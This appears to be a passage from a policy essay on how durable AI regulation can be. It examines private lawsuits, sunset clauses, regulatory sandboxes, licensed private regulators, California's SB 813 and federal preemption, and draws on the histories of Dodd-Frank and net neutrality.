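In *The Litigation State*, Farhang argues that Congress deliberately encouraged private lawsuits, partly so that its laws would be enforced even when presidents opposed them. *Legislating for Litigation* describes such suits as "enforcement insurance". A Democratic Congress could not easily make a Republican president's agencies pursue violations, but it could give victims and their lawyers a reason to do so. The political scientist Robert Kagan uses the term "adversarial legalism" for the wider American habit of making and enforcing policy through lawyers and courts. He saw that it gave people with little political power a way to challenge government and business, but he thought it slow, expensive and unpredictable.

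The strategy grew out of a defeat in the debate over the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Civil rights groups wanted an agency that could order employers to stop discriminating. According to Farhang (2011), in *Litigation and Reform*, conservative Republicans, whose votes the bill needed, removed those powers and substituted private lawsuits. Civil rights groups insisted on fee shifting but still expected the lawsuits to achieve little. In the first half of the 1970s, job discrimination suits rose from about 400 a year to about 4,000, and the groups campaigned to add fee shifting to other civil rights laws.

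### Four ways contestation could protect a constraint

A president can weaken an agency but has no similar control over thousands of private plaintiffs. After Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, his appointees cut inspections, penalties and staff at agencies that enforced civil rights, consumer and environmental law. Farhang found that the rate of private lawsuits under federal statutes rose by 63% during Reagan's first term. Ordinary law firms that hoped to make money handled most of the cases. Advocacy groups were plaintiffs or plaintiffs' lawyers in only 2% of a sample of 1,100 appeals court decisions from 1960 to 2004. The increase doesn't prove that lawsuits made up for the lost inspections, since a lawsuit often follows harm that an inspection might have prevented.

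Suppose 50 law firms each have a 5% chance of suing over a particular violation in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one sues is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

If half the firms close, the chance that at least one sues is still about 72%. But all the firms depend on the same courts. If a ruling made these cases harder to win and cut each firm's chance of suing to 0.5%, that chance would fall to about 22%.

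Lancieri (2025), in *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, likewise treats private suits as a partial safeguard against weak or captured regulators. Large companies can wait for a lenient administration. He notes that reducing the US wireless market from four companies to three took ten years and three attempts under different administrations, and that a completed merger is very hard to undo. An AI developer might also wait for a lenient regulator before publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), after which it could not recall the copies.

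The people who win a right may also stay organised to defend it. In 1981 the Reagan administration drafted a bill to limit the legal fees that people could recover after successfully suing the federal government. It would have amended more than 100 statutes and capped most awards at about $53 an hour, far below what courts had been granting. Farhang reports that no member of Congress, not even a Republican, sponsored the bill, and that a revised version died in a Senate committee in 1984. Advocacy groups opposed the limits, as did law firms that earned these fees and small businesses that had recently gained the right to recover them when they challenged regulators.

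These law firms partly solve Olson's problem of large groups that fail to organise. If the audit law in the earlier example let all 100 million residents sue together over a missed audit that cost them $20 each, the claim would be worth $2 billion. Even a 1% fee would earn their lawyers $20 million, which would give them good reason to oppose repeal. A union has a similar advantage because it already has members, staff and regular negotiations. As Pi and colleagues observe, unions and professional groups often challenge AI systems before anyone has been harmed.

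Judgments and contracts, unlike executive orders, also remain binding whoever becomes president. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that Congress cannot make federal courts reopen their final judgments. A court order that controls a company's future conduct is less secure, because the court may lift it if Congress changes the law it is based on.

Finally, repeated lawsuits can make a practice too expensive to continue. Suppose a practice earns a developer $10 million a year and carries a 10% annual chance of losing a $60 million case. The expected cost is $6 million a year, so the developer continues. If the first successful plaintiff encourages others and the chance rises to 25%, the expected cost rises to $15 million and stopping is cheaper. Larger awards can have the same effect. US antitrust law triples damages, and a tripled award of $180 million would cost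 $18 million a year on average even at the original 10%. But if the developer wins the early cases, fewer lawyers will take the later ones, and the practice becomes safer to continue.

### Why the forum matters more than the crowd

AI accountability researchers often use a model by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and it must be possible for the actor to face consequences, even if the forum doesn't punish anyone. A law that only made developers post their test results online, without anyone being able to question or penalise them, would therefore create transparency but not accountability.

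Pi and colleagues apply Bovens's model, which he developed with public bodies in mind, to disputes over AI. A developer can ignore a petition from five million people asking how it tested a model, but one injured customer with a valid legal claim can seek damages and ask a court to make the company hand over its test records and have its engineers questioned under oath. If an employer breaks a contract clause on AI, a union can often take the dispute to an arbitrator, whose ruling the employer normally has to obey. Pi and colleagues conclude that even a strong coalition cannot make up for a lack of enforceable legal mechanisms.

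A campaign can still bring a powerful forum into the dispute. Bovens notes that an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may expose a problem that parliament then forces an agency to fix. He also counts informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation. Bad publicity may well persuade a company to change, but it can return to its old practice once attention fades. Doing so under a court order would risk further penalties.

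### Slow, expensive and narrow

A lawsuit can take years, and a developer may have replaced the disputed model several times before the court rules. The delay usually hurts the plaintiff more than the developer. Pi and colleagues found that companies and public bodies often deny or play down harm, which forces people with few resources to spend time and money proving it. Fee shifting helps only plaintiffs who win. A lawyer who does $100,000 of work on a case with a 40% chance of success would recover $40,000 in fees on average. Unless the damages are large, the plaintiff may not find a lawyer, and uncertain cases are likely to be common while AI law is new.

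Settlements also bind few companies. If one developer agrees to delete a dataset, its competitors can keep theirs, and the agreement creates no binding precedent for other plaintiffs. The developer that settled may then want legislators to impose the same duty on all developers, which could make it a general rule. But if its competitors face no serious threat of a lawsuit, they have a strong reason to oppose this.

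Other critics think private enforcement is bad government even when it works. Engstrom, in *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers*, reports the complaint that private enforcers are overzealous, uncoordinated and answerable to no one. Fukuyama, in *Valuing the Deep State Part VIII*, blames private litigation, not bureaucracy, for the changing requirements of American regulation. *Legislating for Litigation* offers a partial defence. Using data on major federal regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008, it found that Congress wrote about twice as much policy detail into the parts of a law that relied heavily on lawsuits. Elected legislators therefore kept more control than the critics assume. For AI, that detail could become a problem if it described technology developers no longer used.

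Lawsuits can also provoke a reaction that weakens the law. Lancieri examined all 474 antitrust decisions in the Supreme Court's history and found that, after the mid-1970s, almost all the decisions that significantly changed the law came from private cases. A widespread belief that many private claims were misguided helped justices who disliked antitrust enforcement to narrow the law. This also hampered government lawyers, who relied on many of the same legal standards. Lancieri would let more people sue but keep strict rules for dismissing weak claims early. A poorly chosen AI lawsuit could do similar damage if it led a court to narrow a law that regulators also use.

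### Whether contestation depends on the state

Most legal victories rest on laws that a legislature can amend. Congress created many of the rights to sue that private enforcement depends on, and it can remove them. It restricted investors' lawsuits in 1995 and prisoners' lawsuits in 1996. Courts can also narrow these rights without new legislation. *The Beleaguered Sovereign* (2025) describes how the Supreme Court has cut back rights to sue, demanded more detail in plaintiffs' initial claims and made it harder for workers and consumers to show that they are entitled to sue. Bornstein (2019) adds limits on class actions and the spread of mandatory arbitration, which keeps disputes out of court. Private enforcement is a poor backup for public enforcement if both weaken at once, and Bornstein notes that agencies came under growing economic and political pressure over the same decade.

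Farhang accepted in 2011 that such limits mattered but thought they had reduced private enforcement only marginally. Congress had not reduced the opportunities or incentives to sue under any of the main social regulation statutes of the late 1960s and 1970s. He argued that rights to sue are especially hard to remove because anyone who tries appears to be attacking the underlying rights. Political support for rights to sue may also be broadening. Burbank and Farhang (2021), in *A New (Republican) Litigation State?*, studied bills introduced in Congress from 1989 to 2018 and found that private rights of action were no longer mainly a Democratic cause.

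Contestation also depends on law where no statute creates a right to sue. Judges developed much of the law of negligence and contract, but legislatures can override it. Union contracts depend on labour law that makes employers bargain. Campaigners who want a binding result eventually need a court, regulator or legislature to act.

The state and civil society therefore can't be simply contrasted. Contestation can let people use the state's power without waiting for a regulator, but it doesn't give them binding power outside the state. A hostile president can tell an agency to stop enforcing an AI statute, but needs Congress or the courts to take away a private right to sue under it. Some of the durability that this view credits to contestation thus comes from the veto points that protect statutes.

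A more useful contrast is between constraints that only officials can enforce and those that affected people can enforce too. It also matters whether those people are organised. A right to sue that nobody can afford to use will create few defenders, even if campaigners fought for years to get it.

### What each side would expect

The AI record could support either side in several ways.

| Event | If contestation makes constraints last | If it adds little |
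|---|---|---|
| An administration stops enforcing an AI law | Private lawsuits continue or increase | Few people sue, because the law gives them no right to or the cases cost too much |
| Legislators propose removing a right to sue over AI | Lawyers, unions and affected people often defeat the proposal | The proposal passes, or opponents keep the right out of the law from the start |
| One developer settles a lawsuit | Competitors change the same practice to avoid similar claims | Competitors continue and treat settlements as a business expense |
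| A union contract with AI clauses expires | The union renews or strengthens the clauses | The employer gets them removed in exchange for higher pay |

Results that matched the middle column could still mislead. People tend to sue when they have good evidence, and unions bargain hardest over what their members care about most, so these constraints might have lasted anyway. A better test would compare AI laws with similar duties and opponents, some with a private right of action and some without, and follow both groups through a change of government.

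## The view that AI rules should be easy to change

Some scholars and companies think durability is the wrong goal for AI rules because the technology changes within months. A rule that survives every attempt at repeal can still end up regulating the wrong thing. They would make AI rules easier to revise, or rely on older laws that don't mention AI.

### The case against fixing rules early

When a technology is new, lawmakers can steer it fairly easily but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and changing course is hard. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) apply this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, to AI in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They warn that detailed rules can lock early assumptions into law.

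The computing thresholds that some laws use to identify frontier models are a good example of rules that can become outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many thresholds predate "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from extra training later on. Those thresholds would have missed some models that were plainly at the frontier. He also expects a fixed threshold to cover more small companies as large training runs become common.

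Suppose the hypothetical audit law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and researchers halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer needs only an eighth of the computing to match a model that was at the threshold. The law is unchanged, but it no longer covers models as dangerous as the ones that worried legislators. Ball would regulate the companies at the frontier rather than focus on individual models.

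Early rules can also impose costs before anyone knows how to comply with them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, quotes a letter in which industry groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. The EU had a similar problem when technical standards for its AI Act ran late. Such costs fall hardest on small companies. A $5 million audit costs 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 million a year, but 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion.

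Simple numbers show how strong the case for flexibility can be. Suppose a good audit rule is worth 10 points a year to the public and a badly designed one costs it 5. Legislators have a 50% chance of choosing a good design now and a 90% chance in two years. A rule that they fix now for ten years has an expected value of

10 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5) = 25 points.

Waiting two years and then setting a fixed rule for the remaining eight has an expected value of 68, compared with 73 for acting now and redesigning the rule after two years. On these numbers, a permanent early rule is the worst of the three choices.

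### Designs that make revision easier

| Design | How it works | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. | The rule disappears. |
| Scheduled review | A legislature or agency must reconsider the rule at intervals. | The rule continues unchanged. |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator supervises companies as they test new products, sometimes with temporary relief from certain rules. | The relief ends and the ordinary rules apply. |
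| General law | Courts apply existing law on injury, fraud and contracts to AI. | The law continues, and judges adapt it case by case. |
| Licensed private regulators | Government licenses competing private bodies, and each developer may choose one to certify it. | Certification continues until a body's licence comes up for renewal. |

Supporters of sunset clauses usually argue that legislators rarely repeal laws that aren't working. An article in Lawfare objects that state "experiments" in AI policy without an expiry date tend to become permanent. Scheduled review is less drastic but takes staff time. An early draft of California's SB 813 required a new commission to review its AI standards at least once a year. The Assembly committee changed this to "regularly" because it feared that the commission would otherwise be constantly reviewing them.

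The UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up the first regulatory sandbox, for financial companies, in 2016. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted the idea by the early 2020s. Besides helping companies test products, a sandbox can give regulators evidence about which rules need reform. It may offer little relief from the law. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that other general laws still apply inside the Act's sandboxes, which mainly aim to help companies work out how to comply with a complex set of new rules.

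Dickinson prefers general law, which he values for its stability but which is flexible in a different way. Judges can extend its old principles to new cases without new legislation, as when fraud law applies whatever software the fraudster uses. He describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press to generative AI, in which excitement about an invention turns to fear and then to hasty lawmaking. The moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 partly followed his preference for general law. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, it would have exempted state requirements that applied in the same way to comparable systems without AI.

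Ball agrees that general law has a large role but thinks it is poorly suited to frontier development. If criminals used an AI agent to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer might have had little obligation to prevent any. Injured people could sue the developer, but most such cases settle or fail before trial, so courts would set few precedents. The first detailed safety standards might then come from a jury with no knowledge of AI, in whichever case reached trial first.

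### Competing private regulators

Ball proposes that a legislature set up a government commission to license several private regulators. Each regulator would publish its own safety and security standards and do a yearly audit of the developers it certifies. Developers could choose whether to join. In return for joining, a certified developer could not be held liable for harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It could still be held liable for harm from its own use of a model.

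Ball prefers this to a central regulator partly because of lobbying. He thinks large technology companies have seldom sought the protection from competitors that Dickinson worries about, at least in recent decades. He is more concerned about lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI may replace. A single regulator would give these groups one place to press for limits on AI. He also doubts that Congress would fund such a regulator adequately, since the agency that enforces US export controls on AI chips has lacked money despite support from both parties.

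Competition between regulators could reward the most lenient one. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove legal protection from every developer it had certified. Suppose that protection is worth $50 million a year to a developer and a lenient regulator saves it $5 million a year. If choosing the lenient regulator adds an 8% annual chance of losing a year's protection, the expected loss is $4 million, which is less than the saving. At 15%, the expected loss is $7.5 million, and a strict regulator is the better choice. The safeguard therefore depends on a credible threat of revocation, but if most leading developers used the same regulator, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

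Because joining is optional, a developer could also leave when the rules became inconvenient. It would lose its protection, but it would no longer have to meet the private regulator's standards. The scheme also takes away some injured people's right to sue, a right that supporters of contestation consider one of the best safeguards against a weak regulator.

California has adopted a much weaker version. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), shows that the governor approved it on 9 September 2026. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI systems, and must regularly review those criteria. No developer has to hire one. An earlier version, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, might have protected developers of certified models from liability. The final law says only that an audit is "relevant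 to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This leaves the right to sue intact but removes the main incentive in Ball's proposal. (Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote it, sponsored the bill.)

Keeping these organisations independent is also difficult. The law lets developers pay them at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to investigate an attack involving those models. An evaluator that needs such help may be reluctant to offend the company that provides it.

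### The argument for one national standard

Companies often direct their complaints about early rules at the US states. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that a company operating nationwide must in effect follow the strictest state's law. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asks Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws while it develops a "durable national framework". So this part of the movement against fixed rules also wants a lasting rule, but one written by Congress.

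The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. About $39 billion of this would come from cheaper procurement. He assumed that uniform rules would raise AI use among professional-services contractors by 20% and that AI makes its users 15% more productive, which together would cut the cost of $1.3 trillion in contracts by 3%.

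The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue from an economy that grows faster because businesses adopt AI sooner. He started from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year, and assumed the government would collect 17.3% of the extra output each year. But he attributed the whole gain from AI to preemption, which would be right only if AI added nothing to output through 2035 while state laws remained in force. CCIA itself claims only that adoption would slow significantly. If the tax estimate used the same 20% effect as the procurement estimate, it would fall to about $112 billion.

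The total also depends heavily on which forecast is used. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) estimated savings of up to $269 billion, less than half the later figure, even though it assumed larger procurement savings. Neither estimate subtracts the value of any harm that state laws might prevent.

Conflicting state laws could still be expensive. TechNet, an industry group, warned the California committee that states might adopt technically incompatible standards, which no single product could meet. But where laws differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere instead of building fifty versions, as Crenshaw says companies already do. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, adds that there is almost no enduring federal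 AI law to take the place of state laws. It describes compliance costs as trivial for trillion-dollar companies, though this doesn't address the concern about small ones.

### What easy revision costs

The earlier calculation assumed that legislators would redesign the audit law after two years, but lobbyists might instead persuade them to abolish it. If the first design has only a 50% chance of being good, the revisable rule is still better than the permanent one unless the chance of abolition exceeds about 71%. If legislators are 80% sure that their first design is good, the permanent rule is worth 70 points and the revisable one at most 82. The permanent rule is then better if the chance of abolition is above 18%. How easy a rule should be to change therefore depends on how confident legislators are in it, as well as on how fast the technology moves.

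Frequent revision also favours groups that lobby all the time, since campaigners have to win back public attention for each new fight. A sunset clause makes this worse because supporters of a rule need a new majority to keep it. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, a law that expires every five years has a 64% chance of passing both renewals in its first decade. A law that expires every two years has a 33% chance of passing all five.

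Opponents can gain a good deal even if the law doesn't expire. Utah's AI Policy Act was due to end in May 2025. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* reports that legislators extended it to 2027 and narrowed its disclosure duty in the same year. The narrower duty could be the sensible correction that supporters of sunset clauses hope for or a concession to companies that disliked the duty, and the outcome alone doesn't show which. Preemption can also expire. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have limited its ban on state rules to three years.

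Uncertainty about how long a law will last also hurts the companies that flexibility is supposed to help. Suppose a testing laboratory costs a developer $20 million and saves it $3 million a year compared with hiring outside testers. If the audit law is certain to last ten years, the laboratory saves $30 million and is worth building. If there is a 50% chance that the law will expire after two years, the expected saving is only $18 million, so the developer keeps hiring outside testers. It also has more to gain from repeal than a company that has already paid for a laboratory. An early expiry date can therefore discourage the investment that would have made companies willing to accept the law.

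Abiri similarly argues that development can move faster under shared rules with clear review steps than under sporadic, unpredictable enforcement. Some advocates of flexibility accept this point. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that adaptive regulation should still aim for legal certainty, through "flexible specification rather than premature closure".

### A lasting duty with adjustable details

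Legislators could make only part of a rule easy to change. A statute could permanently require an independent auditor to test every frontier model for its ability to assist cyberattacks, and let an agency update the tests. A law that expires every two years, by contrast, reopens the question of whether anyone should audit the models at all. Legislators may be confident that they will still want outside testing in ten years but have little idea which tests will be useful. US medicines law already combines a lasting duty to prove safety with flexible procedures, and Abiri reports that more than half of new drug approvals now benefit from expedited programmes or special designations.

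This arrangement addresses much of the concern about outdated rules, but it protects the duty better than the details, which a hostile administration could weaken without Congress's approval. Legislators can limit the damage by listing the dangers the tests must cover. They could also forbid the agency to drop a test until it has a replacement at least as demanding.

Lobbyists would then concentrate on the agency's technical work, where developers have the advantage. California's law requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, which may help. A private right of action would let affected people challenge tests that had become meaningless. But a court can enforce a duty to run a named test much more easily than a duty to test "appropriately", so more flexible rules make lawsuits harder to win.

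The agency may also fail to update the rules. Dickinson argues that the procedures for making rules have become so slow and legally risky that US agencies often avoid them and issue informal guidance instead. If he is right, a statute that relies on regular agency updates could become outdated almost as quickly as one with the technical details written into it.

The compromise also would not satisfy people who, like Dickinson, reject the duty itself. Legislators can have similar doubts about a particular rule. If the rule restricts a training method that developers may abandon within three years, an expiry date could be better than a permanent duty with adjustable details.

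## What decades of older regulation show

Laws aimed at frontier AI are only a year or two old, too new to test any of these views. Laws on banks, broadband and pollution have a much longer record, and political scientists have followed thousands of American laws and programmes to see which ones Congress later changed or ended.

### How risk changes with age

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell published one of the largest of these studies in 2010. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, it covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Cuts, alterations and terminations were common, and happened more often after control of Congress switched parties.

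In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik said that during its first ten years, a programme has a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing form, and about a 1% chance of ending outright. He also said that about 15% of programmes end within 20 years. At those annual rates, at least a third of programmes would end or change form by their tenth year, but fewer than a tenth would end outright.

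In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010), Jordan Ragusa used a hazard model to study "landmark" laws from 1951 to 2006. He reported that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years and then falls steadily. According to Good Authority, a political science site, he counted a law as repealed if Congress had removed at least one major provision, so his figures include some laws that were weakened but not fully repealed.

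If Ragusa is right, an AI statute passed in 2025 is most at risk around 2035, and a few early years without trouble are very weak evidence that it will last. If the risk is instead spread evenly over the first decade, a statute that survives five years has already been through half of that decade's risk.

A few months after Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, a large health insurance reform, Ragusa predicted that the law would be most at risk about a decade later. Congress cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero in 2017, abolished a cost-control board in 2018 and repealed a tax on expensive health plans in 2019. Some of the law's lost provisions never took effect (Scheffler, 2024). The timing fits Ragusa's prediction, but the law's opponents also had no president who agreed with them until 2017.

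Patashnik points out that the ban on charging sick people higher premiums, which was popular from the start, survived, while many measures economists had expected to control costs did not. An AI audit law is probably more like the cost controls, because few people would notice what it did for them.

### Who passed the law and who wants it gone

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined how long significant laws last before Congress amends them. They found that laws passed by diverse coalitions are less durable than laws passed by strong, unified ones, which can write the policy they want and protect it from later changes. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of passage, later political conditions, and court decisions also affect the chance of amendment. But they counted amendments that strengthened a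 law as well as those that weakened it, so an AI law that Congress amended every three years to close loopholes would look fragile on this measure.

Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied major repeals from 1877 to 2012. They explain in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* that repeal becomes more likely as voters replace the coalition that passed a law and less likely when the House and Senate are far apart politically, as the theory of veto players predicts. Patashnik reports that they also found that a law supported by the whole majority party is more likely to be repealed than one supported by half of each party.

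This finding and Maltzman and Shipan's could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A compromise between the parties may contain vague or awkward provisions that later Congresses keep amending, even though neither party wants to repeal the law. A party-line law may need fewer amendments, but it gives the other party a reason to attack it. Someone who mainly fears repeal should therefore value votes from both parties, even if winning them makes the drafting somewhat untidy.

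Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, describes unified party control of government as only a weak predictor of repeal. It matters far more whether the majority is united and has just returned after a long time out of power, with a backlog of laws it wants to undo. Republicans met both conditions after winning both chambers of Congress in 1994 for the first time in about four decades. They then repealed the national speed limit, the main cash welfare programme and the Glass-Steagall Act's separation of commercial and investment banking. These laws were between 21 and 66 years old, so a law that survives its first decade can still be repealed.

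Ragusa also argues that repeal is hard because it takes benefits from a concentrated group to give everyone else a small gain. That reasoning fits welfare and subsidies, but it suggests that most limits on AI developers are easier to repeal, because the concentrated gains would come from repealing them.

After the 2024 election, Ragusa predicted that the 2022 laws subsidising chip factories and clean energy had a good chance of surviving because companies in Republican districts received the money. In July 2025 Congress ended the tax credits for electric cars and set earlier end dates for the wind and solar credits, but raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. Eighteen House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal the energy credits prematurely, but only two House Republicans voted against the final bill. Organised beneficiaries kept the chip subsidies but lost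 much of the clean energy support, and the clean energy law would count as repealed under the definition in Ragusa's 2010 study.

### Attacks on the right to sue

Farhang's claim that rights to sue are especially hard to remove has had a more thorough test. In *Rights and Retrenchment in the Trump Era*, Burbank and Farhang (2018) summarise their book *Rights and Retrenchment*, which followed a long conservative campaign against private lawsuits. The campaign's leaders thought repealing the underlying rights was politically hopeless, so they tried to make those rights harder to enforce.

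Attempts to discourage private lawsuits mostly failed in Congress. Burbank and Farhang found 500 bills from 1973 to 2014 that would have reduced legal fees or damages, limited class actions or otherwise discouraged suits. Eleven became law, and eight of those were minor. The other three were two 1990s laws limiting suits by investors and prisoners, and a 2005 law that moved more class actions into federal courts. Most bills of any kind fail, so this count alone doesn't show that rights to sue are unusually safe. But Ragusa and Birkhead compared five types of bill over 60 years and found that repeals were the least likely to pass, after allowing for other differences between the bills.

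The campaign had modest success with the committee that drafts procedural rules for federal civil courts. Corporate lawyers and judges appointed by Republican presidents came to dominate the committee. The estimated chance that a proposal affecting private enforcement would favour plaintiffs fell from 87% in the mid-1960s to 19% by 2014. Yet only 33 of the committee's 262 proposed rule changes in that period affected private enforcement. Burbank and Farhang attribute the campaign's limited success to reforms in the 1980s that opened the committee's meetings to the public and made it justify changes more fully. This supports the argument that procedure can protect a policy, at least when well-organised groups are watching.

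The Supreme Court was much more receptive to limits on private lawsuits. Burbank and Farhang examined 369 of its decisions from 1960 to 2014 on matters such as who may sue and what a winner can recover. By the end of that period, the side favouring private enforcement was losing an estimated 86% of the cases in which at least one justice dissented. Five justices can change the law without facing a filibuster or an election, and technical rulings about procedure attract little public attention. John Roberts, who as a young government lawyer had helped develop the Reagan administration's plans to limit lawsuits, later became chief justice and voted for private enforcement in only 12% of the divided cases studied.

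Private enforcement continued on a large scale, with more than 1.25 million private suits filed under federal statutes from 2006 through 2015. But the record gives some reason to doubt that a right to sue is safe once it is in a statute. Beske (2024) adds that the Court has stopped creating private rights of action under statutes that don't expressly provide them. Victims will therefore be able to sue under a federal AI law only if it expressly gives them that right.

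Government enforcement may not fill the gap. *The Beleaguered Sovereign* describes a growing number of cases in which judges have also restricted what federal government lawyers can do.

Congress can remove a recently issued agency rule more easily than a statute, because the Congressional Review Act lets it rescind the rule by simple majority. In 2017 the Senate split 50–50 over repealing a rule that would have stopped some financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. The vice president broke the tie in favor of repeal, and the rule was rescinded. Burbank and Farhang think the repeal would have had no chance if opponents could have filibustered it.

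### How Congress loosened Dodd-Frank

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act created the agency behind that rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The act also required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe downturn. Regional banks complained that the threshold treated them like the largest Wall Street banks. In 2015 the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank asked the Senate to raise the threshold.

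The House passed a bill in 2017 that would have dismantled much of Dodd-Frank, but it had no realistic chance of passing the Senate. A narrower bill passed the Senate in March 2018 by 67 votes to 31, with 17 members of the Democratic caucus in favour. It reduced requirements for small community banks, which are popular with senators of both parties. President Trump signed the bill that May. The law also raised the general threshold for stricter standards to $250 billion, though it let the Federal Reserve keep them for banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve used this discretion to relax many of those standards.

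The veto points therefore stopped the broad attack on Dodd-Frank but let the compromise through. The law was then almost eight years old, roughly the age at which Ragusa's findings suggest major laws are most exposed.

Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, to just over $200 billion. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed the bank. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May. All three had less than $250 billion in assets.

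In its own review, led by vice chair Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first and then the bank's supervisors. It also concluded that the looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision had contributed. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold enough easily sold assets to cover a month of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve estimated that the bank would have fallen about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short the following February, which would have given supervisors a clear violation to act on.

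Critics of this account point out that supervisors already had 31 unresolved findings against the bank and did not force it to fix them in time. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test assumed falling interest rates, so it probably would not have revealed the main problem. No ordinary cash reserve could have covered withdrawals on that scale. Barney Frank, one of the law's two main authors and by then a director of Signature Bank, denied that the 2018 change was to blame.

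The change probably removed some warnings without being the main cause of the bank's failure. Earlier warnings might have made the bank raise money in 2022, but supervisors had already ignored 31 problems and might have ignored more. The failures also did little to restore the old rules. Regulators proposed stricter capital requirements for banks above $100 billion in July 2023, but banks campaigned hard against them, and the proposal was still unfinished when the administration changed in January 2025.

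The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has fared worse recently, although Congress designed it to withstand political pressure. It got its money from the Federal Reserve without needing annual approval, and its director had a five-year term and protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court removed that protection in 2020. In February 2025 an acting director ordered staff to stop most of their work. That July, Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. An AI agency with the same design would have the same weaknesses.

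### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules forbid internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging them for faster delivery. Congress never wrote these rules into a statute. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) based them on its reading of a 1934 communications law. Three of the FCC's five members usually come from the president's party.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
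|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | FCC, by 3 votes to 2 | It adopted the rules, which took effect in June. |
| June 2016 | Federal appeals court in Washington | It upheld the rules. |
| December 2017 | FCC under a new president, by 3 votes to 2 | It voted to repeal the rules, with effect from June 2018. |
| October 2019 | Federal appeals court in Washington | It upheld most of the repeal but rejected a blanket ban on state net neutrality laws. |
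| April 2024 | FCC under another president, by 3 votes to 2 | It voted to restore the rules. |
| August 2024 | Federal appeals court in Cincinnati | It suspended the restored rules. |
| January 2025 | Federal appeals court in Cincinnati | It struck them down. |

The rules were in force for only about three of those ten years. A new majority repealed them in less than a year, but restoring them took more than three years of the next presidency, mainly because the Senate left a commission seat empty and the remaining members split 2–2. Such a vacancy can help opponents of regulation even if they don't win a vote.

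The final defeat came from a change in how judges read statutes. In 2016 the Washington court had deferred to the FCC's interpretation of the 1934 law. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations, and the Cincinnati court then decided for itself that the law didn't allow the rules. A federal agency that stretched an old statute to cover AI models would run the same risk, even if the president supported it.

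California passed a net neutrality law in 2018. The Justice Department sued to block it but dropped the case in 2021, after a new president took office. Internet providers also sued, and lost on appeal in 2022. The state law was still in force when the federal rules finally ended, which is consistent with a statute being harder to undo than an agency rule. The California law also gave national providers a reason not to openly block websites in other states, so it is hard to judge how much users lost from the federal repeal.

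### The Clean Air Act

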